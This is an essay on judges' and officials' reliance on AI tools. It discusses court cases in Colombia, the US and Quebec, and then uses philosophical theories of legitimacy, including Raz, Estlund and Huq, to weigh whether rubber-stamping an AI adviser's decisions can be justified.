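Colombia's Constitutional Court did ask a judge to explain his use of ChatGPT, in a 2024 case that Giammalva Bonfigli compares with Esquel. The appeal judge had excused the family of an autistic boy from insurance co-payments for his therapy, and had included questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. He told the court that he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. The court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision.

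If a judge reaches a decision before consulting a chatbot, the chatbot can't have made it. But the only evidence that the decision came first was the judge's word, and any judge in the same position could say the same. Disclosure did help the parties, who could see what had come from the chatbot and contest it.

A later Colombian case has better evidence about timing. A man was on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child, with closing arguments scheduled for 19 September 2025. While preparing for them, his lawyer opened the digital case file and found a judgment convicting the man and sentencing him to 18 years. It assessed the evidence, described hearings that had not yet happened and bore the judge's signature. The court explained that an employee had uploaded a draft by mistake and that the judge was going to add the closing arguments later. The judge refused to step aside, and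 a second judge upheld her refusal, reasoning that she had neither reviewed nor changed the draft.

It's an odd defence, because either she had read the document and made up her mind before hearing the defendant's case, or her signature was on an 18-year sentence she had never examined.

The Supreme Court's criminal chamber took the case from her on 2 December 2025 (Corte Suprema de Justicia, *STP21973-2025*). A conviction drafted before closing arguments treated the man as guilty while the law still presumed him innocent, and it gave a reasonable observer grounds to doubt her impartiality. The judges wrote that the trial became "a mere ritual" if the result was already known. They gave the case to the next court in line without annulling the trial.

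The judges addressed AI separately, at the end of the ruling. After the transcript of the victim's testimony, the draft contained an analysis that opened by thanking the user for sharing the testimony and offered to assess how useful it was for a conviction. It closed by offering to help write the reasons. The judges inferred that a chatbot had apparently produced the analysis. Binding rules for Colombia's courts forbid letting AI take over the assessment of evidence, and the judges found that this use went far beyond what the rules allow.

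For this, though, they only urged the Cali court to follow the rules in future, because there was no final judgment and they could not know whether the analysis would have ended up in one. The judge lost the case because the draft came too early, and an equally early draft by a human clerk would have raised the same objection. The timing of the draft is the most useful evidence in these cases because it shows that the arguments did not shape the draft, without relying on the judge's memory or a chatbot's slip.

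A second problem is that, judging by the chatbot's offer, whoever typed the request had asked how the testimony could support a conviction, or had at least received an answer to that question. Even if a judge then checked every line, he or she would have been checking the case for only one side.

### When the mistakes are in the judgment itself

On 22 October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi because of what his orders contained. The case concerned a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His first order, in July 2025, named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated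 parties*).

The evidence that AI was involved comes from the judge's own explanation that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft of the first order, and that the court then published that draft by mistake. His account doesn't establish which errors came from the tool, or how the non-existent case got into the corrected version. The appeal judges did not need to resolve these questions to vacate a later injunction in the same case. They also cited misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, and ordered that a new judge take over the case, without imposing a sanction.

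The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that in April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it cited precedents that did not exist and were probably AI-generated. Justice Martin Sheehan ruled that an arbitrator may not delegate the power to decide to anyone, let alone to a language model.

These outcomes are compatible with the Chubut Tribunal's approach, since the defects were visible in the published texts. Invented authorities are the easiest AI errors to prove, so the proven cases may misrepresent how common other kinds are. Even if all of a judgment's citations are accurate, the judge could have issued it without ever thinking about it.

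### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to decide his case, "without any discretionary human thought". US judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by a machine was not a judicial act, and that issuing it was clearly outside her jurisdiction.

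The federal court in Nevada dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. Berman's *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* quotes the test the court used. The court considered whether the act was a normal function of a judge, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case pending before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, and Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

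This test does not concern how a judge reaches a ruling. A judge who tossed a coin would presumably pass it, but that would not mean judges may toss coins. The decision settles who can be made to pay. Tom's Hardware notes in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* that the decision does not determine whether Parlade used AI or whether the law allows a judge to use it that way. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

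Immunity matters for owning a decision because owning it includes answering for it afterwards. If a litigant can't sue, the judge has to answer in other ways, mainly through appeals and judicial discipline. The Chubut chamber's referral of the trial judge was a disciplinary step, and Giammalva Bonfigli notes that it survived the reversal.

### Quebec's attempt to draw the line in advance

Courts can also tell judges beforehand which work to do themselves. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), several of its judges were already using AI tools by 2024 without institutional oversight. The court ran a supervised trial with 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026. On 31 August, the chief judges of the province's four levels of court signed common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes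 directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

The chief judges state that no judge may delegate the power to decide, in whole or in part. In their more detailed advice, they recommend that judges not use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence, assess credibility, settle the outcome or write any part of the reasons. Judges may consider it for minor tasks, such as correcting the language of texts they have already written, putting facts they have already identified in date order, or summarising a document without interpreting it. They must still check everything against the source.

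Quebec's advice is that judges should not use AI on draft judgments, even to correct the language. So even on the most innocent reading of the Esquel line, that the judge wrote part IV himself and only wanted better prose, he would have gone against that advice. The Cali analysis of the victim's testimony would have gone against nearly all of it.

Under the guidelines, an AI tool may help to report what someone said and in what order, but only the judge may determine what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction works well for finding a date in a contract but less well for a summary, because reducing forty pages of testimony to one requires deciding what is unimportant enough to leave out. The Australian minister in Peko-Wallsend lost because of such an omission in a brief. Going back to the transcript is the right safeguard, but a judge who rereads all forty pages saves little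 time, and the guidelines acknowledge that checking can cancel out the gains.

An optional checklist at the end comes closest to providing the evidence that the Chubut and Colombian courts lacked. Judges can use it to ask whether they worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool, whether they kept a record of that work, and whether their use of the tool could be disclosed without damaging public confidence. A dated note of the judge's provisional view would be much better evidence of who decided than a later assurance. But the checklist is not binding, and the guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. The note would stay with the judge, and a litigant who suspected AI use would be no better placed than the man in Esquel would have been if his judge had deleted the line that revealed it.

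## Judging the procedure: does it matter who decided?

When courts and regulators ask whether an official really decided, they assume that the answer matters. The hardest case for this assumption is a rubber-stamped decision that happens to be right. Suppose that a year after the refusal, an auditor picks the family's file from a sample. She reads all twelve pages, sends an inspector to the flat, and learns that a builder could fix the damp in a week. She concludes that she would have refused priority too, so the family got the correct answer even though the housing officer never read the mother's letter.

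Someone who accepts a decision's result may still object to who made it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) treats legitimacy as the question of why those who control an automated system are entitled to make its decisions. It finds that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as accuracy and efficiency. Four views in political philosophy avoid this confusion, basing an official's entitlement on authorisation, equality, the reasons she can give, or whether she heard the people affected.

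### Authorisation

On the simplest view, the family has to accept the refusal because the public, through the council, gave this officer the power to refuse. If a neighbour broke into the office and sent the family a refusal on city paper, they could ignore it even if it applied the housing rules correctly.

The officer's signature makes her letter different from the neighbour's, but how different depends on the role the council gave her. If it gave her the power to issue refusals, she has used it. If it gave her the job of judging applications, she has passed that job to a system the council never chose, and her signature hides this. The wording of the rules is a decent guide to which role the council intended. Applying a rule about "fewer than three bedrooms" takes only a count, but a rule about homes "unsuitable for the household" makes little sense unless the council expected somebody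 to judge.

This view doesn't favour humans as such. A council with the legal power to do so could vote to let a system decide, as the British Parliament did with computers for benefit decisions, and tenants who disagreed would know whom to vote out. When officials rubber-stamp a system's decisions, they give it the same power without a vote.

### Knowing better and being in charge

To argue that the AI adviser is entitled to decide because it gets more files right is to commit what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics. Estlund's reply to the would-be expert ruler was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Earlier in the same debate (Cato Unbound, 2006), he had allowed that his morally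 wise mother might do better than the economists, but said that this settled nothing.

Estlund thinks the argument for rule by those who know best doesn't explain why knowledge gives them authority. If knowing best were enough to give people the right to make and enforce laws, then whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholics were correct. He proposes that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including some whose views are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet this condition.

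For a bedroom count, the AI adviser's claim to expertise might well pass, because an inspector can check the answers and publish an error rate. Nobody can produce an error rate for how much damp a family should put up with, because people disagree about the right answer. Fabienne Peter is more willing than Estlund to let expertise count. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, she defends Joseph Raz's theory of authority and argues that expertise can justify political authority. She adds that accountability still matters, because political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise.

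The fallacy also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A council that votes to adopt an accurate system doesn't commit it, because the authority still comes from the council. A manager who tells the officer to sign whatever the system recommends, because it is usually right, comes much closer to committing it.

### Equality

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about justice and tend to see it in the light of their own interests, everyone needs an equal say in making the laws. If a few people made them, the rest could not see for themselves that the laws treated them as equals, even if the few meant well. Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim against being anyone's social inferior, and that living under the power of someone who doesn't answer to them as equals can make them inferiors. This is true even if that person always decides well,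 as a master might for a servant.

The housing officer has a great deal of power over the family for six minutes. On the equality view, she is still not their superior, because the power belongs to her office, she uses it under rules, and she answers for it through her managers to a council that the mother can vote against. Whether the refusal is correct makes no difference to this, just as the master's good judgement doesn't make him any less a superior.

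The AI adviser is harder to place. A program is not a person, so it is hard to see how it could be anyone's social superior, and a refusal from a machine may involve less subordination than one from an officer who enjoys refusing. The supplier's engineers are the people to worry about if the council let them decide how much damp matters. An officer who signs the decision without checking it does nothing to control them.

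Christiano accepts a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out how to achieve them. So he need not object to a system that finds the fastest way to match families with flats. But deciding how much damp one family should tolerate so that another can move sooner is a choice about aims, which he leaves to citizens.

### Reasons

John Rawls argued that people who use political power over their fellow citizens should be able to justify it with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. He called this public reason, and he mainly had constitutions and basic justice in mind, not administrative details such as bedroom counts. Reuben Binns extends the idea to software in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*. He argues that decision-makers owe the people affected a justification for their system's outputs,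 and that public reason helps determine whether that justification is adequate.

Suppose the AI adviser had picked up a pattern in which families who apply in December often withdraw within a year, and had marked this family down for applying then. Even if the pattern were real and the refusal were correct on other grounds, the mother could still reasonably object that the month she applied is no reason to leave her children where they are.

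Kate Vredenburgh defends the demand for reasons on more practical grounds, deriving a right to explanation from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who deal with a powerful institution need to know its rules so they can put their case well, and how it applied those rules so they can spot its mistakes.

Even when a refusal is correct, only the auditor knows that. The family would have received the same letter if it had been wrong, so they need an explanation to tell whether it was. The explanation also has to give the system's actual reason. If the letter cites "enough bedrooms" but the system relied on the month, the mother will spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing, and an officer who never looked at the case can't correct her.

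None of this requires a human to have made the decision. If the system applied a published rule and the letter reports that accurately, the family can understand the reason and challenge it.

### Being heard

One reason to take account of the mother's letter about the damp is that applicants know things about their own lives that the city's records leave out. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. But if the refusal is correct, the applicant's knowledge is a much weaker reason, because her letter would not have changed the outcome. It then supports only the complaint that the city risked getting her case wrong. An AI adviser that processes every word might even run less of that risk than an officer who has six minutes for the case.

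The other reason applies even when the result is correct. The legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan holds that the law's claim on a citizen's allegiance depends on her taking part as a morally responsible equal. On that view, a city that accepts a letter, leaves it unread and refuses "after careful consideration" has wronged the mother whatever the inspector finds. The AI adviser may be able to quote her letter, but nobody who answers for the refusal has taken in what she said. Anyone who thinks a hearing requires such a person to take it in has the most direct reason for wanting a human to decide.

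Hearing from other people may also affect what political scientists call losers' consent, which is whether people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept it as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 online crowd-workers faced decisions, on policies such as raising the minimum wage, that went against their stated preferences. Some explored a display that mapped where other participants probably stood and let them listen to recordings of those people's experiences. Those who used the display reported more trust and rated the decisions as more legitimate.

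An AI interviewer had collected the recordings, so people can still accept a decision that goes against them when a machine was part of the process. But nobody in the experiment stood to lose a home, and the ratings measure only whether people thought the decision was legitimate, which they could be wrong about.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher extends the concerns about reasons and participation to government as a whole. He defines algocracy as a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so constrain how people can take part in them. Humans may still supervise such a system. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

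He illustrates the danger with an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products sit side by side, and a worker filling an order has to follow the route it plots. Everyone understands the purpose, but nobody could find anything without the software. A housing officer who sees her files only as AI summaries is in much the same position, since she can examine a case only through what the system shows her.

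Danaher counts good results towards legitimacy, and he accepts that algorithms can predict some things better than human experts and may be less biased. But he argues that knowing a system tends to get things right is not enough, because respect for people's moral equality means that they must be able to scrutinise the factors it relies on.

He also doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some systems are too complex for a reviewer to follow. When only experts can follow a system, citizens and courts have to take their word for it, which replaces rule by algorithm with the rule by experts that worried Estlund.

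*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* sensibly corrects this argument by claiming that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because opaque government goes on to violate rights and duties. In the housing case, this makes what the family received more important than how the AI adviser works. If an officer could justify the refusal from the file and the council's rules, without mentioning the system, it would matter much less that nobody understood how the system reached its recommendation. An officer who only signs the refusal can't give that justification.

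### Huq against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) rejects all the main arguments for such a right. He first points out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the model, select the data and set the goal. A right to a human decision can therefore only mean a right to human involvement after the machine has classified someone, and its defenders have to explain why involvement at that stage matters so much.

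His most awkward example is close to the housing case. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story as a warning about machines. Huq replies that a policy has to be judged by all its cases, including those where a reviewer turns a right answer into a wrong one. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessment tools less accurate. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. (Those differences are weaker evidence, since two judges can disagree without either being wrong.)

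He also objects to limiting review to people who appeal. He expects wealth, education and class to predict who appeals, and a reviewer can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. If an undeserving applicant wins, someone needier may go without. If the law lists in advance which facts count, a new fact from the applicant may be irrelevant.

Huq is equally sceptical that dignity requires a human decision. A few minutes in front of a powerful stranger who may dislike you can be humiliating, and a machine's impersonal treatment may be kinder. He adds that governments do many things without giving reasons, from street stops to the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals, and that a system's designers have already built their reasons into it. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, from a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets common industry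 standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The city would then spend its money on testing the AI adviser across thousands of files, and much less on rereading them one at a time.

Huq's argument is strongest against people who want a human to decide because they expect more accurate answers, and weaker against people who object even to a correct refusal. He concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to Allan's view of participation, and says only that he doesn't find it compelling.

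He would also not use machines for decisions with an ethical element, because he thinks they can't make such judgements well, now or in the foreseeable future. On his account, the AI adviser could handle the bedroom count but not the damp. If machines came to make ethical judgements well, he would lose his reason for excluding them. Someone who holds the equality view would still have a reason, because theirs doesn't depend on how well the machine judges.

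Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the premise that human judgement is so flawed that adding or substituting a machine must improve on it. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But some scholars who worry about automated power also doubt the right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Europe's version of the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs ways to foster human agency that don't rely only on humans in the loop.

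### Chomanski's queen

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski defends deference to machines with stories about a queen, Oona, who judges criminal cases. An ideal Oona would weigh the evidence and give her true reasons, but the realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. She then acquires a sage who announces whether the defendant is guilty but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage's advice, so Chomanski concludes that her subjects should welcome the sage.

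Next, Oona develops a knack for judging that she can't put into words. She becomes even more accurate but can no longer explain every verdict, and Chomanski thinks her subjects should welcome this change too. Finally, the auditors discover that the sage judges better alone than with Oona, and she starts to defer whenever they disagree. If she is equally accurate using her knack and deferring to the sage, and can't fully explain her verdicts in either case, Chomanski sees no reason to accept one arrangement and reject the other.

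He adds that human explanations are often worth less than they seem. In research on bail decisions, judges said they had considered factors such as the defendant's ties to the community, but they had actually followed the prosecutor's recommendation. A fair assessment of an opaque machine would compare it with judges like these.

Chomanski takes the demand for understanding seriously. A city that held its public consultation somewhere people could reach only by helicopter would not have consulted them properly. Similarly, a government can't call a system comprehensible just because anyone could understand it after expensive training, especially if the system mostly makes decisions about the poor. But most voters don't study how governments make decisions now, with or without algorithms. Since they have little understanding to lose, he suggests, people should ask whether the machines improve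 results.

The last step of the queen's story is weak. Oona decides when she relies on her knack, but if she always defers to the sage, the sage decides and she announces it. The two arrangements are equally accurate, and people get equally little explanation under either. However, the sage has no crown, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about authorisation. The point about voters is also incomplete, because a voter who never applies for housing loses little by not understanding the system, while the mother has every reason to want to know how it works.

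### Ministers, clerks and ghost-written decisions

The law has long accepted letters that civil servants write for ministers and judgments that clerks draft for judges. If a minister may adopt a civil servant's draft, why can't the housing officer adopt one written by the AI adviser?

This objection defeats any theory that requires the person who signs a decision to have written the text or done all the analysis. But the people who draft for officials work under arrangements that make it safer to rely on them, and an AI adviser lacks some of these.

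A minister who doubts a draft can ask the civil servant who wrote it why the letter about the damp didn't affect it, and the civil servant can admit that he never saw the letter. An official can ask an AI adviser built on a language model the same question and get a fluent answer, but that answer is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the recommendation. In one respect the software is easier to examine, because the city can run the file again without the damp and see whether the recommendation changes, which nobody can do with a civil servant's memory. Being able to question a human adviser helps outsiders less than officials, since courts rarely allow anyone to question clerks about a judge's deliberations.

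The civil servant can also lose his job, which gives him a reason to be careful. The city can cancel the supplier's contract, but that is a blunt penalty for one bad refusal, and the company may have had little to do with the mistake. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* argues that accountability is a social practice, one that is still being developed for algorithms. The gap in accountability is more serious because a flaw in the AI adviser can affect every officer's files on the same day, while a careless caseworker spoils only his own.

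Civil servants and law clerks are appointed under legal rules, which was part of the reasoning in Carltona, whereas a city buys its software. This difference is less decisive, because councils have long adopted reports by outside consultants who held no office. In those cases, much depends on whether the official who did hold office examined the report.

The last difference is the power to refuse. A clerk who thinks a ruling is unlawful can tell the judge, decline to draft it or resign, so a ghost-written judgment has usually been acceptable to the consciences of two people. An AI model may also refuse some requests, but largely because of how its developer trained it, and the developer has no duty to the city's tenants.

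The official's freedom to refuse can also shrink. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to analyse unemployment hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the document or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the state agency would then investigate the discrepancy. A referee with five minutes per case will notice that only disagreement leads to an investigation, whereas a judge can rewrite a clerk's draft without setting off an inquiry. The investigations may still be a sensible way to find faults in the software.

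Some human ghost-writing was never defensible either. A minister who signs a stack of unread letters can explain the decision to the family no better than the housing officer can. Danaher similarly argues that deference to experts, though certainly part of how governments work now, may not be worth preserving. Long practice justifies signing other people's drafts only where someone in the chain weighed the case and can answer for it.

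### How the housing officer fares

The table compares three ways of reaching the same correct refusal. In the third, the council has openly voted to let the system decide, and a person hears appeals.

| View | She signs without reading | She reads the file and agrees | Open automation with human appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Met in form; not met if the council entrusted her with judging | Met | Met, if the law lets the council do this |
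| Equality | Not met if the supplier settled the damp question | Met if she settles it under the council's rules | Met if the council sets the rules and can change them |
| Reasons | Not met unless the letter happens to give the real ground | Met if the letter gives her reasons | Met if the letter gives the system's real ground |
| Being heard | Not met | Met | Met only for families who appeal |

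The bare signature does best on authorisation. The council gave this officer the power to refuse and she meant to refuse, so the letter came from the right person. But her signature does very little to provide reasons, because she doesn't know whether the system relied on bedrooms. She hasn't read the letter either, so she couldn't explain the refusal if the mother phoned.

Open automation does better than the rubber stamp on authorisation, and its decision letter can do better on reasons, because nobody has to pretend that a person weighed the case. The officer who reads the file has a clear advantage only on being heard. A city that cares mainly about the other three views could reasonably prefer an openly automated system with a good appeals desk to a tired officer with a quota. A city that thinks it owed the mother a human reader will have to give the officer more than six minutes, at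 least for files with a letter like hers.

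## Judging the result: can better decisions make up for it?

Paying the housing officer to read every file uses money that the city could spend on flats. Someone who cares mainly about results will ask how families benefit from her reading. If the AI adviser already puts the right people at the front of the queue more often than she does, perhaps the city has done right by families, whoever made the decisions.

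*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) recounts how critics attacked the European Commission and Council because voters controlled them only indirectly. Defenders replied, drawing on Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy, that an institution can also earn legitimacy by solving problems, for example by building a common market. An AI adviser is even further from voters than the Commission is, so its defenders need the same argument.

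The reply is strong where offices do badly now. Engel describes a chronic gap in modern states between the rules and what administrations manage to carry out, which often hurts some groups more than others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI can improve first decisions where error rates are already high and officials are inconsistent, despite the risks of automation bias and opacity. If two officers treat the same damp bedroom differently, a family's chances depend on which officer gets its file.

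### Raz's test

Joseph Raz's theory gives this argument its most exact form. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks why anyone ought to subject their will to somebody else's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that an authority must do something for the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its parts:

- **Normal justification thesis.** People would act better on reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by following those reasons directly.
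- **Independence condition.** The matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry would fail this, however good the matchmaker.
- **Dependence thesis.** The authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Preemption thesis.** The directive replaces those reasons, so people shouldn't weigh them all over again.

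Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member with no opinion about the toys still has a reason to comply, because she wants the club to run well and the board is better placed to judge what that takes.

An AI adviser could pass this test for the officer. If, as supposed earlier, the AI gets 3 files in 100 wrong and she gets 8 wrong, she does better to defer to it. Preemption means she also shouldn't balance the recommendation against her own impressions, because letting her own view back in would also let in some of her own mistakes.

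The family never had the job of allocating flats, but the system may still serve a reason the family has. Suppose the mother agrees that flats should go to the neediest first. She knows her own file well but has never seen the others, so she can't easily judge where hers belongs in the queue. She would probably follow her own principle better by accepting the system's answer than by acting on her own judgment.

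The test is too easy to pass. A university with a more accurate system would pass it too, but letting that system refuse the mother a flat would repeat the expert/boss fallacy. Raz accepted that his conditions are not always sufficient. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* concludes that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate, and Rondel (2012) similarly argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes can't fully explain democratic authority.

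The official would add practical authority. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe something. An AI adviser needs only theoretical authority. It can be the best available guide to whether the family qualifies, while the power to refuse them comes from the officer's decision.

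That alone would contribute little, since she could do it without looking at the case. But in Raz's theory, a directive can preempt only reasons within the authority's jurisdiction, however weighty or trivial those reasons are. If the system compared bedrooms with family size but couldn't take damp into account, its recommendation doesn't displace damp as a reason, and the officer has to weigh it herself. Raz's theory therefore gives her a real job, though she can do it only if she knows what the system leaves out.

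In *How AI Affects the Legitimate Authority of Courts*, Follesdal applies the same test to judges and finds that legitimacy is more at stake when AI shares or takes over their discretion.

### Good by whose standard?

People who disagree about how much damp is tolerable also disagree about which refusals are good results. Placani counts this vagueness as a weakness of Raz's theory, since people who can't settle what reason requires can't tell whether an authority helps them follow it.

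Even a factual prediction involves such a choice. Courts in the United States use risk tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that somebody has to decide whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance counts as high risk. With a lower threshold, courts jail more people who would have done no harm, and with a higher one, they free more who go on to offend. People can use statistics to describe that trade-off, but not to decide which side of it to prefer. The city must likewise decide how sure to be that a family qualifies before giving it a flat.

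Language models have their own values. Engel reports an experiment that tested four of them on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. Claude mostly refused to push a man off a bridge or to let a patient die who would otherwise have lived, while the other three mostly chose to do so. Instructions to reason differently worked well on Gemini but hardly at all on Llama. If a council switched to another supplier's model, its housing policy might therefore change without a vote.

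Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found a similar difference between a model and judges. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's ruling fit precedent. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had done the opposite. Whether the model judged better depends on how much a reader values treating like cases alike over showing mercy, and a more capable model wouldn't settle that question.

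The defender of results can reasonably reply that officials also set thresholds, only less visibly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of applying a lower threshold. A council can debate a published threshold and change it, but it can't easily do the same with sixty officers' hunches. This reply works only if the council sets the threshold itself rather than inheriting the supplier's.

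### Accuracy that the public cannot see

Raz also requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, in the sense of forming reliable beliefs about it. Placani doubts that they usually can. She argues that Raz's test may only give them reason to act as if an authority were legitimate. The mother may accept the refusal because the city's system is probably better than her guess, and still not know whether its authority is legitimate.

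Her beliefs could be wrong in either direction. Engel notes that people may not notice whether government is good or bad. Stone and Mittelstadt worry more about undeserved trust, because automated systems look objective, many are proprietary, and people stop questioning an institution once they deal with it every day.

One remedy is to measure the AI's accuracy and publish it, as medicine does with its treatments. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that they work. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) discusses this comparison and accepts that opacity is easier to tolerate where statistical studies and randomised trials can measure how good the guidance is, but denies that many other uses of AI are like that.

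The accuracy of decisions can be hard to measure. In bail cases, a court learns whether the people it released came back, but never whether the people it jailed would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it means that a judge's mistakes in jailing people go undetected. In housing, there may be no later event that shows a refusal was right. The city should pay an auditor to reread a sample of files, but on a question like whether damp is tolerable, the published "accuracy" would be how often the system agrees with the auditor.

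### The family that the system got wrong

Even if the system is accurate and everyone can see it, a family it wrongly refused can still say that a 97% success rate does not justify the refusal to them.

They are right that it isn't. The lower error rate justifies the city's choice of method, but it doesn't justify this refusal, which was a mistake. But, as Huq argued about Catherine Taylor's case, a policy has to be judged by all its cases. In 1,000 files, the officer working alone would get 80 wrong and the AI adviser 30. If the city went back to the officer for the sake of those 30, it would make mistakes about 50 more families, who would never learn that a better method had been available.

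The reply assumes that mistakes fall more or less at random, but an AI adviser's may not. A tired officer makes scattered mistakes, whereas a system that can't take damp into account will get the damp cases wrong every time, so the same kind of family keeps losing out while everyone else gets better odds. Those families have a much stronger complaint than bad luck, and a better average doesn't answer it.

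Some scholars hold that a judge should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's position, which a machine can't be. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts this ideal for human judges but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. Whether better results could make up for the family not having a person decide therefore depends on whether a human decision is valuable only as a means to such ends.

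### Do people want a say or a result?

Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) tested a version of that question in *Outcomes or participation?*. In their experiment, 98 people, mostly students in Trento, Italy, each earned 100 units of experimental currency by moving sliders on a screen. They were each asked to pay 30 units in tax, but nobody would check whether they did. The tax went to one or more of ten public bodies, ranging from the Red Cross and the local hospital, which nearly everyone approved of, to the army and the tax police, which few did.

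By default, the recipient was picked at random. Participants could bid part of their earnings to switch to a system that used their preferences, either to give everything to the most popular body or to split the money among several. They also said how much tax they would pay under each system.

Participants clearly wanted a say, and on average they bid between 4 and 5 units for it. They paid about 4 units of tax when chance picked the recipient, about 8 when the most popular body took everything, and about 11 when several bodies shared it.

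But the bids depended heavily on what participants expected a vote to produce. Participants also guessed which three bodies would be most popular. According to the fitted model, someone who approved of none of their three guesses would bid about 1 unit, and someone who approved of all three would bid about 5. As Engel later put it, people were mostly using input legitimacy as a technology for getting output legitimacy.

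The researchers also report that having a say had a small separate effect. Their main check for it is weaker than it looks. Every participant chose a tax under all four systems, so controlling for individual tastes could not have changed the average difference between the systems. Better support comes from another of their models, which projects that even someone who approved of none of the ten bodies would pay roughly 4 to 5 units more when the group chose. More influence did not make up for disliked recipients, though; the two effects added together.

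This result gives some support to those who defend an accurate AI adviser. But the students were choosing where a few euros went, which is different from having somebody read a letter about one's own bedroom. Like the crowd-workers' ratings, the result also concerns only perceived legitimacy.

### Do officials and AI decide better together?

So far we have compared the officer with the machine. Most governments promise a third option, in which the two correct each other's mistakes.

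The longest record of whether algorithmic advice improves decisions comes from risk tools in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. In the first randomised field trial with judges, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending were not significantly different from those of judges who saw none.

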